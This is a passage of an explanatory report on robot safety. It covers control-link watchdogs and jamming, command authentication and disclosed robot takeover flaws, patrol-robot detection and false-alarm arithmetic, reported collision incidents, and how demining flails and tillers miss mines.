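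Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a more demanding version for its four-legged robot Spot. The robot sends a number, and the controller must return it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer. The exchange shows that a working program is at the other end of the link, but not whose program it is, since anyone can flip digits. It also does not show that the operator is awake, because the program answers automatically.

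A short time limit stops the robot quickly when the link really fails, but it also causes false stops when a few messages go missing by chance. Suppose the control unit sends a message every 0.1 seconds, each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, and the losses are independent. If p is the chance of loss and the robot stops after k misses in a row, the average number of messages before a false stop is:

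N = (1 − p^k) / (p^k × (1 − p))

For three misses, this gives a false stop about every 1,110 messages, or 111 seconds. For five, it gives one about every 111,110 messages, or 3.1 hours. Each extra miss makes false stops roughly ten times rarer and delays a genuine stop by only 0.1 seconds. At 8 kilometres an hour, the robot travels up to 67 centimetres before a three-miss watchdog reacts and up to 1.1 metres before a five-miss one reacts. Five looks like the better choice, although a two-hour task would still have only a 52 per cent chance of finishing without a false stop.

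This calculation does not hold under jamming, because messages are then lost in bursts. If the average loss stays at 10 per cent but each lost message has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, bursts last one second on average and a new one begins about every ten seconds. Of these bursts, 81 per cent last at least three messages and 66 per cent at least five. The three-miss watchdog therefore stops the robot about every 12 seconds, and the five-miss watchdog stops it about every 15 seconds instead of every 3.1 hours.

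To get back to one false stop in 3.1 hours, the robot would have to wait for 68 misses in a row, or 6.8 seconds, before stopping. In that time it could drive 15 metres with nobody in control. Even this assumes that the bursts end at random, whereas someone with a jammer can leave it on for hours. A loss rate measured on a quiet test ground is therefore a poor basis for setting the watchdog of a machine that may face jamming.

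A partial remedy is for the robot to respond in stages, from mild to drastic. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which Spot logs the loss of contact after 10 seconds, starts walking back after 15, cuts power to its motors after 25 and switches itself off after 60. A machine with a spinning tool would have to start responding much sooner.

A watchdog's settings matter more than whether the robot has one. *Failsafes*, a page in the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, gives a default limit of five seconds without messages from the ground station, during which a vehicle moving at 8 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres. That watchdog stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected. The E-Stop watchdog on Spot accepts any limit up to 65,530 seconds (over 18 hours), and since software version 3.3 the robot can run without it. A buyer should ask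 which limit will be in force during operations.

### What the machine does next

Once the timer runs out, the machine can cut power and stop, hold its position with the power on, retrace its route, or continue on its own. By default, Spot sits down and then powers off. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that a sudden loss of motor power makes the robot drop, so the company recommends letting it settle before cutting power.

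Spot can also walk back the way it came to try to regain the signal. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that the robot walks unsupervised, which can be dangerous for anyone nearby, and that if it gets trapped it may keep trying until the battery is nearly flat. The operator can limit how far it goes, but the limit applies to straight-line distance, so the robot may walk considerably further on a winding path. A strict watchdog may also cut the motors before the robot gets back.

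ArduPilot offers a similar choice between holding, returning and continuing the mission. Its basic return mode sends the vehicle home without following the outward path, which could be disastrous in a minefield. A separate mode retraces the path.

The table applies the four responses to three machines.

| Machine | Stop | Hold | Retrace | Continue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flail in a mined field | Chains stop, but the vehicle stands among mines | Same, with the engine running when people arrive | Covers beaten ground, which may still contain missed mines | Chains turn with nobody watching for people |
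| Disposal robot beside a device | Arm may drop its load | Arm keeps still while the battery lasts | Suits an approach with an empty gripper, but can drag the device after contact | Robot acts on a bomb without the operator's judgement |
| Patrol robot on a fence | Harmless on an empty path, but can block an exit | Much the same as stopping | Often brings it back into range | Can finish its round, but its alarms reach nobody |

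If a flail loses its control signal, it should probably stop rather than back out along the lane it has beaten, because the operator cannot see whether somebody has walked into that lane. The disposal robot's arm should have brakes that clamp when the power fails, so that a flat battery doesn't release the load. A patrol robot has the most options when it loses its link because it already drives itself. But an intruder may want to cut that link, so the guardroom should treat its loss as an alarm and send someone to look.

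A robot that loses its control signal usually stops, and somebody then has to fetch it. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how two local people on bicycles stopped and pulled the robot out with a rope. In *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025), a commander describes sending a robot with a winch to rescue one that was stuck. Russian forces destroyed the rescuer, and the stuck robot then freed itself. Mud caused both incidents, but a crew whose robot loses its signal must also choose between risking a person, risking a second robot and abandoning the first.

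If the control link comes back while people are standing next to the robot and the operator's stick is still pushed forward, a badly designed robot will lurch toward them. ArduPilot avoids this by requiring the operator to take back control deliberately after the signal returns.

### When someone else gives the orders

A watchdog timer does not protect against a takeover, because an attacker who sends valid messages keeps resetting the timer. The robot also needs a way to verify who sent the messages.

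Authentication lets the robot reject forged commands. The control unit and the robot share a secret key, which the control unit uses to generate a code for each message. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code. A counter in each message lets the robot reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading the commands or watching the video. Neither authentication nor encryption prevents jamming, because a jammer only has to drown out the messages.

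Update control protects the software that does the checking. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), Spot checks the cryptographic signature on each program before running it and on each update before installing it. If a program fails the check, the system prevents further operation. Boston Dynamics holds the signing keys, so the customer depends on the company to guard them and to keep issuing updates. A faulty update with a genuine signature would still pass the check.

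Some robots on sale have lacked the most basic protections against takeover. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. In 2025 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, warned that one version's control protocol had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could pose as the operator's tablet and gain full control (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*).

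The following July, INCIBE issued a second warning, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), about a version of the robot's control app. Someone on the robot's local network could steer it, watch through its cameras and operate its emergency stop, or lock out the real operator. Neither advisory lists a fix or mentions an attack that used the flaws.

Researchers also found a flaw in the wireless set-up of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker could use it to take complete control of a robot, and the attack could spread from one robot to the next, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models. The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025, and by their account the company stopped replying in July. After they published their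 findings in September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

Unitree seems to have handled the next case better. When Olivier Laflamme disclosed further flaws in its G1 EDU humanoid in August 2026, nobody had publicly verified a complete fix (SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*). Unitree released new software within days that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). He praised the company's quick response.

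The same article summarises a database of published flaws launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or waiting for the user to do anything. Only 127 have confirmed evidence of a fix. These figures count known flaws and do not measure what share of robots is vulnerable.

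These disclosures also depend on which robots researchers can obtain. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Disposal robots and flails are neither, so their absence from these disclosures is only weak evidence that they are secure. For owners of the affected Unitree robots, Mayoral-Vilches recommends using an isolated Wi-Fi network and switching off Bluetooth. Both measures make sense for any robot that does not need those connections to do its task.

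### Does jamming justify more autonomy?

A robot that can drive without a control link is appealing if an enemy can jam that link. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's centre for artificial intelligence, considers the ability to work under intense electronic warfare key to the contest with Russia, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. He says the goal is battlefield effectiveness rather than 100 per cent autonomy.

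The most publicised evidence is a 20-kilometre supply run that the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported in 2026. *93% of route without operator*, a Censor.NET report based on the regiment's account, describes how a separate ground robot first travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then followed the model, using cameras to recognise the road and any obstacles. Its operator could adjust the route and set the speed for each section, and drove the robot for 1.4 kilometres.

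This was supervised autonomy, with an operator watching and sometimes steering. Several later articles omit the steering. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* mentions the 1.4 kilometres, but the same outlet's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that the robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention, as does UNIAN's article. All of these articles rely on the regiment's account, so having several of them does not strengthen the evidence.

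The robot drove 93 per cent of the route by itself, and an operator controlled it for the remaining 1.4 kilometres. The published accounts do not include the reason for the takeover, so the effect of jamming on this mission is unclear. If the robot could not manage that stretch by itself, it would have stopped there without a link and delivered nothing. If the operator took over only as a precaution, the robot might have got through. The 93 per cent figure therefore cannot be read as the share of missions the robot would complete alone.

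They also leave out whether the link was ever jammed or lost, how many earlier attempts failed, how fast the robot drove and how old the scan was. No independent observer appears to have confirmed the drive. The regiment's battalion commander, Andrii Kopach, says that such robots depend less on a continuous link. That is plausible, but this run did not test it because an operator could step in. A convincing test would switch off the link at unannounced points on several routes and record how often the robot reached its destination.

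The need for a prior scan also limits the method. Another robot has to get through first to make the scan, and it may need a link of its own. Cameras can spot a tree that has fallen since the scan, but they are unlikely to see a freshly buried mine.

Of the machines considered here, a patrol robot is the closest match for navigation from a previously scanned map, because it follows the same fence every night and its owner can scan the route at leisure. A flail has to work on ground that nobody can safely scan from close up, and it destroys the surface on which the scan relies. In bomb disposal, driving is the smaller part of the job. The operator also uses the link to decide what to touch and when to fire the disrupter, and a map cannot replace that judgement. If jamming cuts the link, there is reason to let a robot drive itself back into radio range, but a disrupter or gun should stay inactive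 while the link is down.

Jamming is only one reason robots fail to arrive. The Lowy Institute reports that, according to one Ukrainian officer, they fall short of their destination four times out of five in some conditions. The causes given are Russian drones and rough terrain. Software that drives well without a control link might choose a better path over rough ground, but it would not stop the drones.

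## How patrol robots detect people and respond to them

A patrol robot that drives itself along a fence has to detect people so that it can alert a guard to intruders and avoid hitting anyone, including the intruders. The two functions may share a camera, but they need different settings, and a robot can be good at one and bad at the other.

### From sensor to response

The Patrover, a South Korean outdoor patrol robot, uses mostly separate sensors for detecting incidents, driving and mapping. Its manufacturer says in ZDNet Korea's *사람 구하고 불끄고, 미아도 찾아준다* (2024) that four cameras, a thermal camera and microphones detect events such as a scream or a person lying on the ground. Laser scanners at the front and rear and 14 ultrasonic sensors help it drive, and another laser scanner maps the surroundings out to 50 metres.

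Software searches each camera image for shapes that resemble people and gives each shape a confidence score. If the score passes a threshold, the software follows the shape from image to image and applies preset rules, for example that nobody should be in the yard after 10 p.m. When a person breaks a rule, the robot sends an alert to a control room. In Gwangju, staff who receive alerts from the Patrover robots check the situation and call the police if necessary, according to 프레시안's *장윤기 사건 지역에 도입된 'AI 순찰로봇', 정작 사건 발생시간엔 순찰 안해*.

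Staff can also speak through the robot. In a demonstration described in Segye Ilbo's *자율주행 순찰로봇이 도심 골목 지킨다* (2022), a robot in Seoul's Gwanak district automatically detected a drunk man sitting in an alley and notified the district's control centre. An employee told him over the robot's loudspeaker to go home, and staff called the police when he didn't react.

Collision avoidance is fully automatic, because a robot could hit someone before a guard looked at the picture. Range sensors measure the distance to the nearest surfaces many times a second. If something is in the robot's path, the computer slows the wheels, then steers round the object or stops. The Gwanak robot paused when a person stepped in front of it and then drove round them. In *대도시 ‘로봇·AI 행정’ 경쟁…“효율성이 ‘인간적 유대’ 대체 못 해*, 오 describes similar behaviour by a patrol robot that a reporter followed through a park in Seongnam. The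 robot steered round him when he came close, and when he blocked its way it gave a spoken warning and stopped.

### Which mistakes cost more

Patrol robots detect people both to find intruders and to avoid collisions, and errors have different consequences in each task. A robot that misses an intruder may allow a generator to be stolen, whereas one that misses a child in its path may run the child over. A false detection during collision avoidance delays the robot by a few seconds, but a false intruder alarm takes up a guard's time and reduces the guard's trust in the robot.

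Collision avoidance has to treat an unknown object as a person. The robot should slow down and stop for anything solid in its way, whether or not the software recognises it, even if it turns out to be a bin. If the robot stops needlessly too often, it needs better sensors before anyone lets it drive at objects it can't identify.

The same rule would make an intruder alarm useless, because the guardroom would get too many false alerts from objects such as bins. An alarm needs stronger evidence, so it will sometimes miss someone. If braking and the alarm share one person detector, raising its threshold to cut false alarms also makes the robot more likely to run into someone the software only partly recognises. Braking therefore needs its own threshold, and preferably its own sensors.

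### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the sensors register 10,000 moving things, of which one is an intruder and the rest are foxes, branches and staff. The software raises the alarm for 99 per cent of intruders (its sensitivity) and for 1 per cent of harmless things (its false alarm rate).

The 9,999 harmless things produce about 100 false alarms, and the intruder produces 0.99 of a real one on average. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

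0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) = 0.98 per cent

A patrol robot's detector may flag 99 per cent of intruders and correctly ignore 99 per cent of harmless things. If only one in 10,000 of the things it checks is an intruder, about one alarm in a hundred will be real, because even a 1 per cent error rate on so many harmless things produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A second sensor can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first, the two sensors' errors are independent, and the guard is alerted only to things that set off both, roughly half the alarms will be real. The table compares this with other arrangements.

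| Arrangement | Intruders detected | False alarms per 10,000 detections | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor that never misses an intruder | 100% | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with a 0.1% false alarm rate | 99% | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, alarm if both react | 98% | 1 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors, alarm if either reacts | 99.99% | 199 | 0.5% |
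| Two sensors, alarm if both react, but half of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 98% | 50 | 2% |

Perfect sensitivity barely changes the share of real alarms, while a tenfold cut in the false alarm rate raises it ninefold. The last row is probably closer to what many buyers get. A fox is warm and moves, so it can set off a thermal camera and a radar together. Two cameras running the same software are worse, because if one misclassifies a shadow as a person, the other probably will too. The second sensor should have different weaknesses from the first. Headlights, for instance, may cause a camera to make errors but don't affect radar.

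If the robot registers 500 moving things a night, the guard gets about five false alarms a night and one alarm for a real intruder every three weeks or so. The guard therefore checks about a hundred false alarms before a real one. It would be reasonable to assume that the next alarm is false too, but that assumption would be wrong when an intruder does come.

Operators can't reliably watch screens continuously, because people become slower and less likely to spot suspicious events after 20 to 30 minutes, according to earlier research cited by Thomas, Marshall and colleagues in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*. Too many screens and too much information make this worse.

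A robot that raises no alerts is also hard to judge. A Knightscope K5, an American security robot about 1.5 metres tall, patrolled a car park in Dublin, Ohio, for almost ten months without generating an alert, according to Excélsior's *Despiden a robot de tránsito que patrulló 10 meses* (2026). The city ended the programme early because the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs", a spokeswoman said in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. There may have been nothing to detect, but a robot that missed every incident would have left the same record, and only staged intrusions could show whether it was working.

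### The SAPIENT trial

In 2015 British researchers demonstrated SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), a system that combines data from many sensors before it alerts anyone. The demonstration used fixed sensors rather than a patrol robot, but the design allows for sensors on vehicles.

Thomas and colleagues describe a fenced area containing four shipping containers and surrounded by three thermal cameras, four radars, four laser scanners and two ordinary cameras that could turn and zoom. Each sensor had its own computer, which identified what the sensor detected and sent a short message with the object's position, type and behaviour, and a confidence score. A central program, the decision module, combined these messages and sent alerts to an operator's map. It could request a snapshot from a sensor, but the sensors did not stream video to it.

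Combining reports from different sensors allowed each sensor to be more sensitive. Designers generally set a sensor to report an object only when its confidence in the detection reaches 50 per cent. Some SAPIENT sensors began reporting at 20 per cent, because the decision module could suppress a doubtful report that the other sensors contradicted. The module also kept an estimate of each sensor's performance, including its false alarms.

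A person specified the zones to protect and the kinds of threat to look for. The system then steered its cameras and radar beams, followed people and raised alerts without human control. When one camera had to watch a suspect in one zone and search another, the software tracked the uncertainty about each zone. The longer the camera watched the suspect, the greater the chance that somebody had entered the other zone unseen, so the software occasionally turned the camera briefly to check it. The software also sent the operator a separate warning when gaps in coverage made a zone's status uncertain. The operator still decided how to respond to an intruder.

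The researchers staged three scenarios. The first was a simple approach to the fence amid harmless traffic, and the second tested the individual sensors. In the third, attackers came from both sides at once and disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal camera. All three sensors reported the tampering. The decision module detected that one side of the fence was no longer covered and redirected a camera and another radar to it, while still checking the entrance from time to time.

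This is good evidence that the parts worked together, including after sabotage. It is almost no evidence of how many intruders the system would miss, because the researchers collected no performance measurements and described the event as a demonstration. One display showed 100 per cent confidence that two crawling intruders were human, but that was the software's own score. The researchers also admit that a real site would be unlikely to have so many overlapping sensors.

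In its slides, Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, rated the 2015 system at technology readiness level 4 to 5 on a scale of nine, roughly the step from laboratory tests to tests in realistic surroundings. The slides list further demonstrations up to 2020, some against drones and in urban settings. SAPIENT has since become a NATO standard, according to sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026). The UK government claims that combining different types of sensor makes the picture they produce more resilient to deception and false alarms. The arithmetic above supports this claim when the sensors fail for different reasons, but the government gives no figures for it.

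If a sector produces too many false alarms, the central software can lower the sensitivity of the sensor there, sUAS News reports. This reduces the number of false alarms the operator has to deal with on a windy night, but persistent false alarms, whether accidental or deliberate, can also leave part of the fence less well protected. The system should limit how far the sensitivity can fall and notify the guard whenever it changes.

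### What a moving detector misses

A sensitivity of 99 per cent counts only the people who pass in front of the sensors, and a patrol robot is away from any given spot most of the time. The robot in Jeonju, South Korea, covers an 8-kilometre round trip at 4 kilometres an hour, according to Seoul Shinmun's *전북자치경찰 자율순찰 로봇, 안전 지킴이로 떴다* (2026). If its cameras can recognise a person at 50 metres (an assumed figure), it has a given spot in range for a minute and a half on each pass. With two passes in every two-hour round, it observes that spot 2.5 per cent of the time.

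Charging, limited hours and bad weather also leave gaps in coverage. A reporter from Pressian (프레시안) watched a Patrover in Gwangju patrol for about 24 minutes and then charge for 30. Police had introduced the robots after a murder that took place just after midnight, but the patrols ended at 11.30 p.m. Somebody who knows the timetable can avoid the robots without a disguise. Heavy rain and snow also restrict patrols.

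A patrol robot is better used for taking a closer look, with fixed sensors watching the whole fence. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a design in which sensor towers and the robot look for people who are trespassing, loitering or lying down. An alert sends the robot to the place, and an officer watches live video to decide whether the emergency is real. The robot's visit can rule out many false alarms, but only if it detects something the first sensor could not. If the first sensor mistook a bush for a person, running the same software on a second picture of the bush might repeat the mistake.

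Detecting people from a moving robot is harder than from a fixed camera. With a fixed camera, software can learn what an empty yard looks like and flag any change, but a moving camera's whole picture keeps changing. The turning cameras in the SAPIENT trial used a method, originally developed for cars, that recognises the human outline without a reference view of the background. The software then estimated the object's real size and compared it with human measurements to cut false alarms. The thermal cameras had categories for crawling and climbing as well as walking.

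Software trained on too narrow a set of examples can fail badly. The best-known case is an exercise with US Marines, recounted in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* and in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

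The story is weak evidence about today's detectors. It rests on the memory of one DARPA official, Phil Root, who told it to Scharre. PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* quotes Scharre's book, so it does not independently confirm the story. Neither account includes the detector's error rates or how it performed against people who simply walked up. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what the technology could do in 2023.

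The detector missed the Marines in all eight attempts, which suggests a particular weakness, because a detector that usually copes with such tricks would be very unlikely to miss every time. If the attempts were independent, its detection rate against these tricks was below about 31 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They may not have been independent, because at least two pairs of Marines used the same trick. The software had learned to recognise walking Marines, and its training examples did not include somersaulting ones. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI systems that do well in narrow circumstances can do "miserably" outside their training data.

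Root also remembered hearing the two Marines under the box giggle the whole way. A microphone or a sentry might have detected them. More varied training examples should help a camera detect people who crouch or crawl, but no training set will include everything an intruder might try. A second type of sensor, or a guard who checks the image, doesn't depend on the same examples.

The makers of current patrol robots and the police forces that use them do not appear to publish detection rates, so it is unclear how much the robots have improved. A criminologist at Jeonju University, which helps run the trial there, told Seoul Shinmun that regular drills had confirmed that the robot reports incidents without mistakes. The article does not give the number of drills. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot detects at least 99 per cent of intruders, a tester would need about 300 staged approaches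 without a miss. These would have to include darkness, rain, crawling and partly hidden people, because people walking past in daylight would test very little. The tester would have to measure the false alarm rate separately, over weeks of ordinary nights.

A patrol robot also has to pass on what it detects. When police in Gwangju demonstrated their robot on 21 September 2026, its flame sensor worked, but the spoken fire warning intermittently failed to play, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police to push ahead with $33M patrol robot plan* (2026). The police postponed its deployment to 20 October. When a reporter from 프레시안 visited on 22 September, a robot left its charging station and announced a nonexistent fire. South Korea's police still plan to spend 45 billion won on 300 patrol robots in 2027.

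### Collisions and other accidents

The most disputed accident with an unarmed security robot happened on 7 July 2016 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, when a patrolling K5 weighing about 300 pounds (136 kilograms) and a 16-month-old boy came into contact. "The robot hit my son's head," his mother, Tiffany Teng, told a local television station, according to *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016). She said he fell face down and the robot kept moving forward. The parents also said it ran over his right foot, which swelled, according to Security Sales & Integration's *K5 Security Robot on Shopping Mall Patrol Runs Over Child*. He had no broken bones.

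The manufacturer's incident report describes a different sequence. According to Knightscope (2016), the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. It resumed its patrol once the family had picked him up and the path was clear. The company acknowledges a scrape on his leg and a bruise with minor swelling.

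In both accounts, the robot and the boy made contact and the boy was hurt. The accounts differ on whether the robot stopped and whether it ran over his foot. The company's own versions also differ slightly. In its written report, the robot stops when the boy runs into it, but in its account based on the robot's video, reported in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the robot stops before he runs into it. An independent examination of the video could settle much of this, but none seems to have been published. 404 Media's article nevertheless states as fact that the robot rolled over the boy's foot.

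Knightscope reported that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors did not show the fault that an obstacle would cause. The wheels may never have touched the toddler, or his foot may have been too small an obstacle to trigger either signal. Liu, in *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*, reads the report as an admission that the sensors failed to register an obstacle correctly, which goes further than the report's wording.

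On either version, the collision avoidance was not good enough for a small child who changes direction without warning. The robot typically moved at about one mile an hour (1.6 kilometres an hour), so the blow would have been mild, but a 136-kilogram robot rolling onto a small foot is dangerous at any speed. To steer round a toddler, the robot has to guess where the child will go next. Stopping early and waiting is safer, though it slows the patrol.

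Knightscope said that its K5 robots had run for over 35,000 hours without any other reported incident. The parents said a security guard had told them that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier. This is hearsay, but if true, it would contradict the company. Even if this was the only injury, one case in 35,000 hours is too few to give a reliable rate. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be more than five times as high.

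A year later another K5 left its patrol zone in Washington, D.C., and ended up in a fountain. Knightscope ruled out foul play and rain, and blamed the algorithm that detects wheel slip. A robot that estimates its position partly from how far its wheels turn can drift off course if they spin without gripping. Sensors that detect obstacles may also miss a step down or a pool, so such places need a physical barrier, or the robot needs a sensor that checks for solid ground ahead.

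On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table and knocked about 20 flowerpots to the ground. The robot had failed to recognise the lower part of the table as an obstacle, according to 김 (2026) in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*. The report mentions only property damage, which the police planned to cover through insurance. Tables are hard for robots to detect because the legs are thin and the top may be above the laser's scanning height. A person bending over a pram or sitting on a bench with outstretched legs presents a similar problem, so the crash should be taken seriously even though people joked about it online.

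Minor injuries from security robots rarely make the news, so the shortage of reported cases in 2025 and 2026 doesn't prove that there were none. An incident with another kind of robot shows a hazard that a collision test would miss. In Macau in March 2026, a promotional humanoid robot frightened an elderly woman by waiting behind her on a narrow pavement. She was not physically injured but went to hospital as a precaution, according to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026). A patrol robot that stops silently behind somebody at night could easily frighten them too, so it makes sense to fit these robots with lights and a quiet sound that people notice from a distance.

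In the other accident, in Tallinn on 26 October, a delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light, and a bus braked sharply but hit it. The transport company counted up to nine injured passengers, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The robot touched none of them; they had been standing inside the bus and fell. Starship, the robot's operator, blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. A patrol route that crosses a site's access road carries the same risk.

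### Blocking, pushing and vandalism

A patrol robot must not push through people, so anybody can hold it up by standing in front of it, as the reporter in Seongnam did. Designers should keep this rule despite the nuisance. A crowd can also surround the robot and block its cameras' view of everything behind the crowd. The robot should then stay where it is, report that it cannot move or see, and leave the guard to decide whether the crowd is harmless, such as a school class, or a diversion. Fixed cameras should cover the route in the meantime.

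Spoken orders soon lose their effect. Robots on a campus in Tempe, Arizona, used to tell a frequent visitor, Adam Pioth, that he was trespassing. He told 404 Media that they would later just "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow". Before that, he had filmed a robot ordering an onlooker to leave and the onlooker outwitting it. A robot cannot enforce such an order unless a guard is close enough to come.

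Dirt, rain, tape or a coat can cover a sensor, and the danger is that the software will treat a blank picture as an empty yard. Each sensor should check that it still receives a plausible signal and report when it doesn't, as the SAPIENT sensors did when the attackers tampered with them. If the robot needs the blocked sensor to avoid collisions, it must also stop, because it can no longer tell whether anyone is in front of it.

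Patrol robots can detect a push or a blow more easily than a disguise, because an accelerometer registers the jolt. In 2017 a man attacked a K5 in Knightscope's own car park. Its alarms sounded immediately, and employees came out and held him until the police arrived, according to Fortune (2017). The robot returned to service with a few dents. Few customers have the manufacturer's staff nearby, and on a remote fence someone might take half an hour to reach the robot after the same alarm.

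A robot that has been pushed over should cut power to its wheels and stay down until a person has inspected it. It is heavy enough to trap a leg, and a blow can damage the battery or misalign a sensor without leaving an obvious mark. Before it patrols again, someone should check that it still stops for a person-sized dummy and for an object as low as a toddler's foot.

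## What demining machines miss and how distance protects people

A mine that a flail misses stays in the ground until a deminer finds it or somebody steps on it, whereas a fixed camera or a guard may still notice an intruder that a patrol robot misses. Demining organisations therefore search the ground after their machines have passed. They also keep people well away while the machines are running, because exploding mines throw fragments and a flail can throw its own hammers.

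Very little of this work is automatic. An operator, working by remote control or from an armoured cab, steers the machine, sets its working depth and speed, and watches for wire, rocks and missing parts. The tool turns the same way whether or not there is a mine under it, and the operator gets no signal when it fails to set one off.

### Flails

*A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, 2004) describes a flail's stroke in two stages. First, the spinning shaft pulls the chain straight and drives the hammer into the ground. The pressure spreads through the soil and weakens with distance, so a mine near the hammer may explode or break up even if the hammer never touches it. Then the shaft drags the chain through the soil, and the chain buckles.

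The first stage produces nearly all of the useful effect. Most of the problems arise in the second, when the dragging chain loosens soil that then settles over any remaining mines. The chain can also hook a mine and fling it forwards or sideways, and it snakes from side to side, leaving narrow ridges that no hammer has touched. This account comes from Canadian defence research that was largely theoretical and never involved a live minefield, though photographs of flailed ground do show the loose soil and the ridges.

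A flail working at a depth of 20 centimetres loosens roughly twice as much soil as one working at 10. Operators in Bosnia and Lebanon told GICHD that they got better results at 10 centimetres or slightly less, but many contracts required 20.

Driving too fast also leaves gaps. If the shaft turns 400 times a minute (an assumed figure), each hammer strikes the ground every 4.2 centimetres at 1 kilometre an hour. At 2 kilometres an hour, the speed Rovertech gives for its new Zmiy, the gap is 8.3 centimetres, nearly the width of a small anti-personnel mine. On some machines one engine drives both the vehicle and the flail, so the flail slows in difficult ground. At 200 turns a minute and 2 kilometres an hour, the gap grows to 17 centimetres.

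Rocks more than about 5 centimetres across shield the mines beneath them and break a flail's chains. If the flail loses a hammer, it leaves an untreated strip that the operator may not notice at once. HMA Global SOPs' *Mechanical Demining* (2018), a set of standard operating procedures for humanitarian mine action, therefore requires the crew to replace the part and flail again, generally starting five metres before where they noticed the loss.

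Even a perfect strike will not set off every mine. The PMN-2 and VS-50 have fuzes that resist a sudden blow, so a flail is unlikely to trigger them. Tripwire-operated fragmentation mines often survive too, although the flail usually tears away the wire. HMA Global SOPs include a photograph of a PMN-2 that a large flail threw to one side. Another shows a fragmentation mine in a flail's tracks with its tilt-sensitive fuze still attached.

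Sources disagree about how often flails throw mines. GICHD calls it relatively rare and records only one case in about 2.5 million square metres that Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, prepared in Angola. But the charity believed this land held few mines, so the flails had few to throw. Even a rare throw can be serious, because the mine may land on ground that people think is safe.

The evidence that flails make surviving mines more sensitive is weaker. Demining coordinators in southern Lebanon suspected that flails were shifting the firing pin in one type of Israeli mine and so contributing to accidents. But similar accidents had happened where no flail had been used, and GICHD did not hear this concern in any other country it visited. HMA Global SOPs treat the danger as real, which is a sensible assumption for deminers because a damaged mine gives little outward sign of what will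 set it off.

### Tillers

A tiller's teeth cut the soil directly and have no effect on a mine below their reach. Operators have reported that a mine within reach can also escape, either by passing under the drum in a thin layer of loose soil or by rolling along in the earth that the drum pushes ahead of it. That earth spills out at the sides, and if the mine lands on the strip already treated, the machine will not pass over it again. GICHD considered both effects possible rather than probable because nobody had measured them.

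The weight of tillers is another drawback. Most of the tillers GICHD reviewed weighed 32 to 46 tonnes. In soft ground, a tiller can push a mine deeper, and repeated passes may push it deeper still. In rocky ground, a single large rock lifts the whole drum, so it digs less deeply across the full width of the lane. A tiller can also partly crush some anti-tank mines and leave them more sensitive.

In 2002 and 2003 the German army used a tiller called the Minebreaker 2000 on about 38,000 square metres near Bagram airbase in Afghanistan. Polish engineers then searched the land by hand. They confirmed that the machine had detonated or broken up about 80 buried anti-personnel mines, and found two Iranian YM-1 mines intact. The YM-1 explodes only after at least a second of steady pressure, which the fast-turning drum could not apply. The tiller missed only two of about 82 mines, or 2.4 per cent,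 but it might have missed nearly all of them on land mined entirely with YM-1s.

### Excavators and sifting buckets

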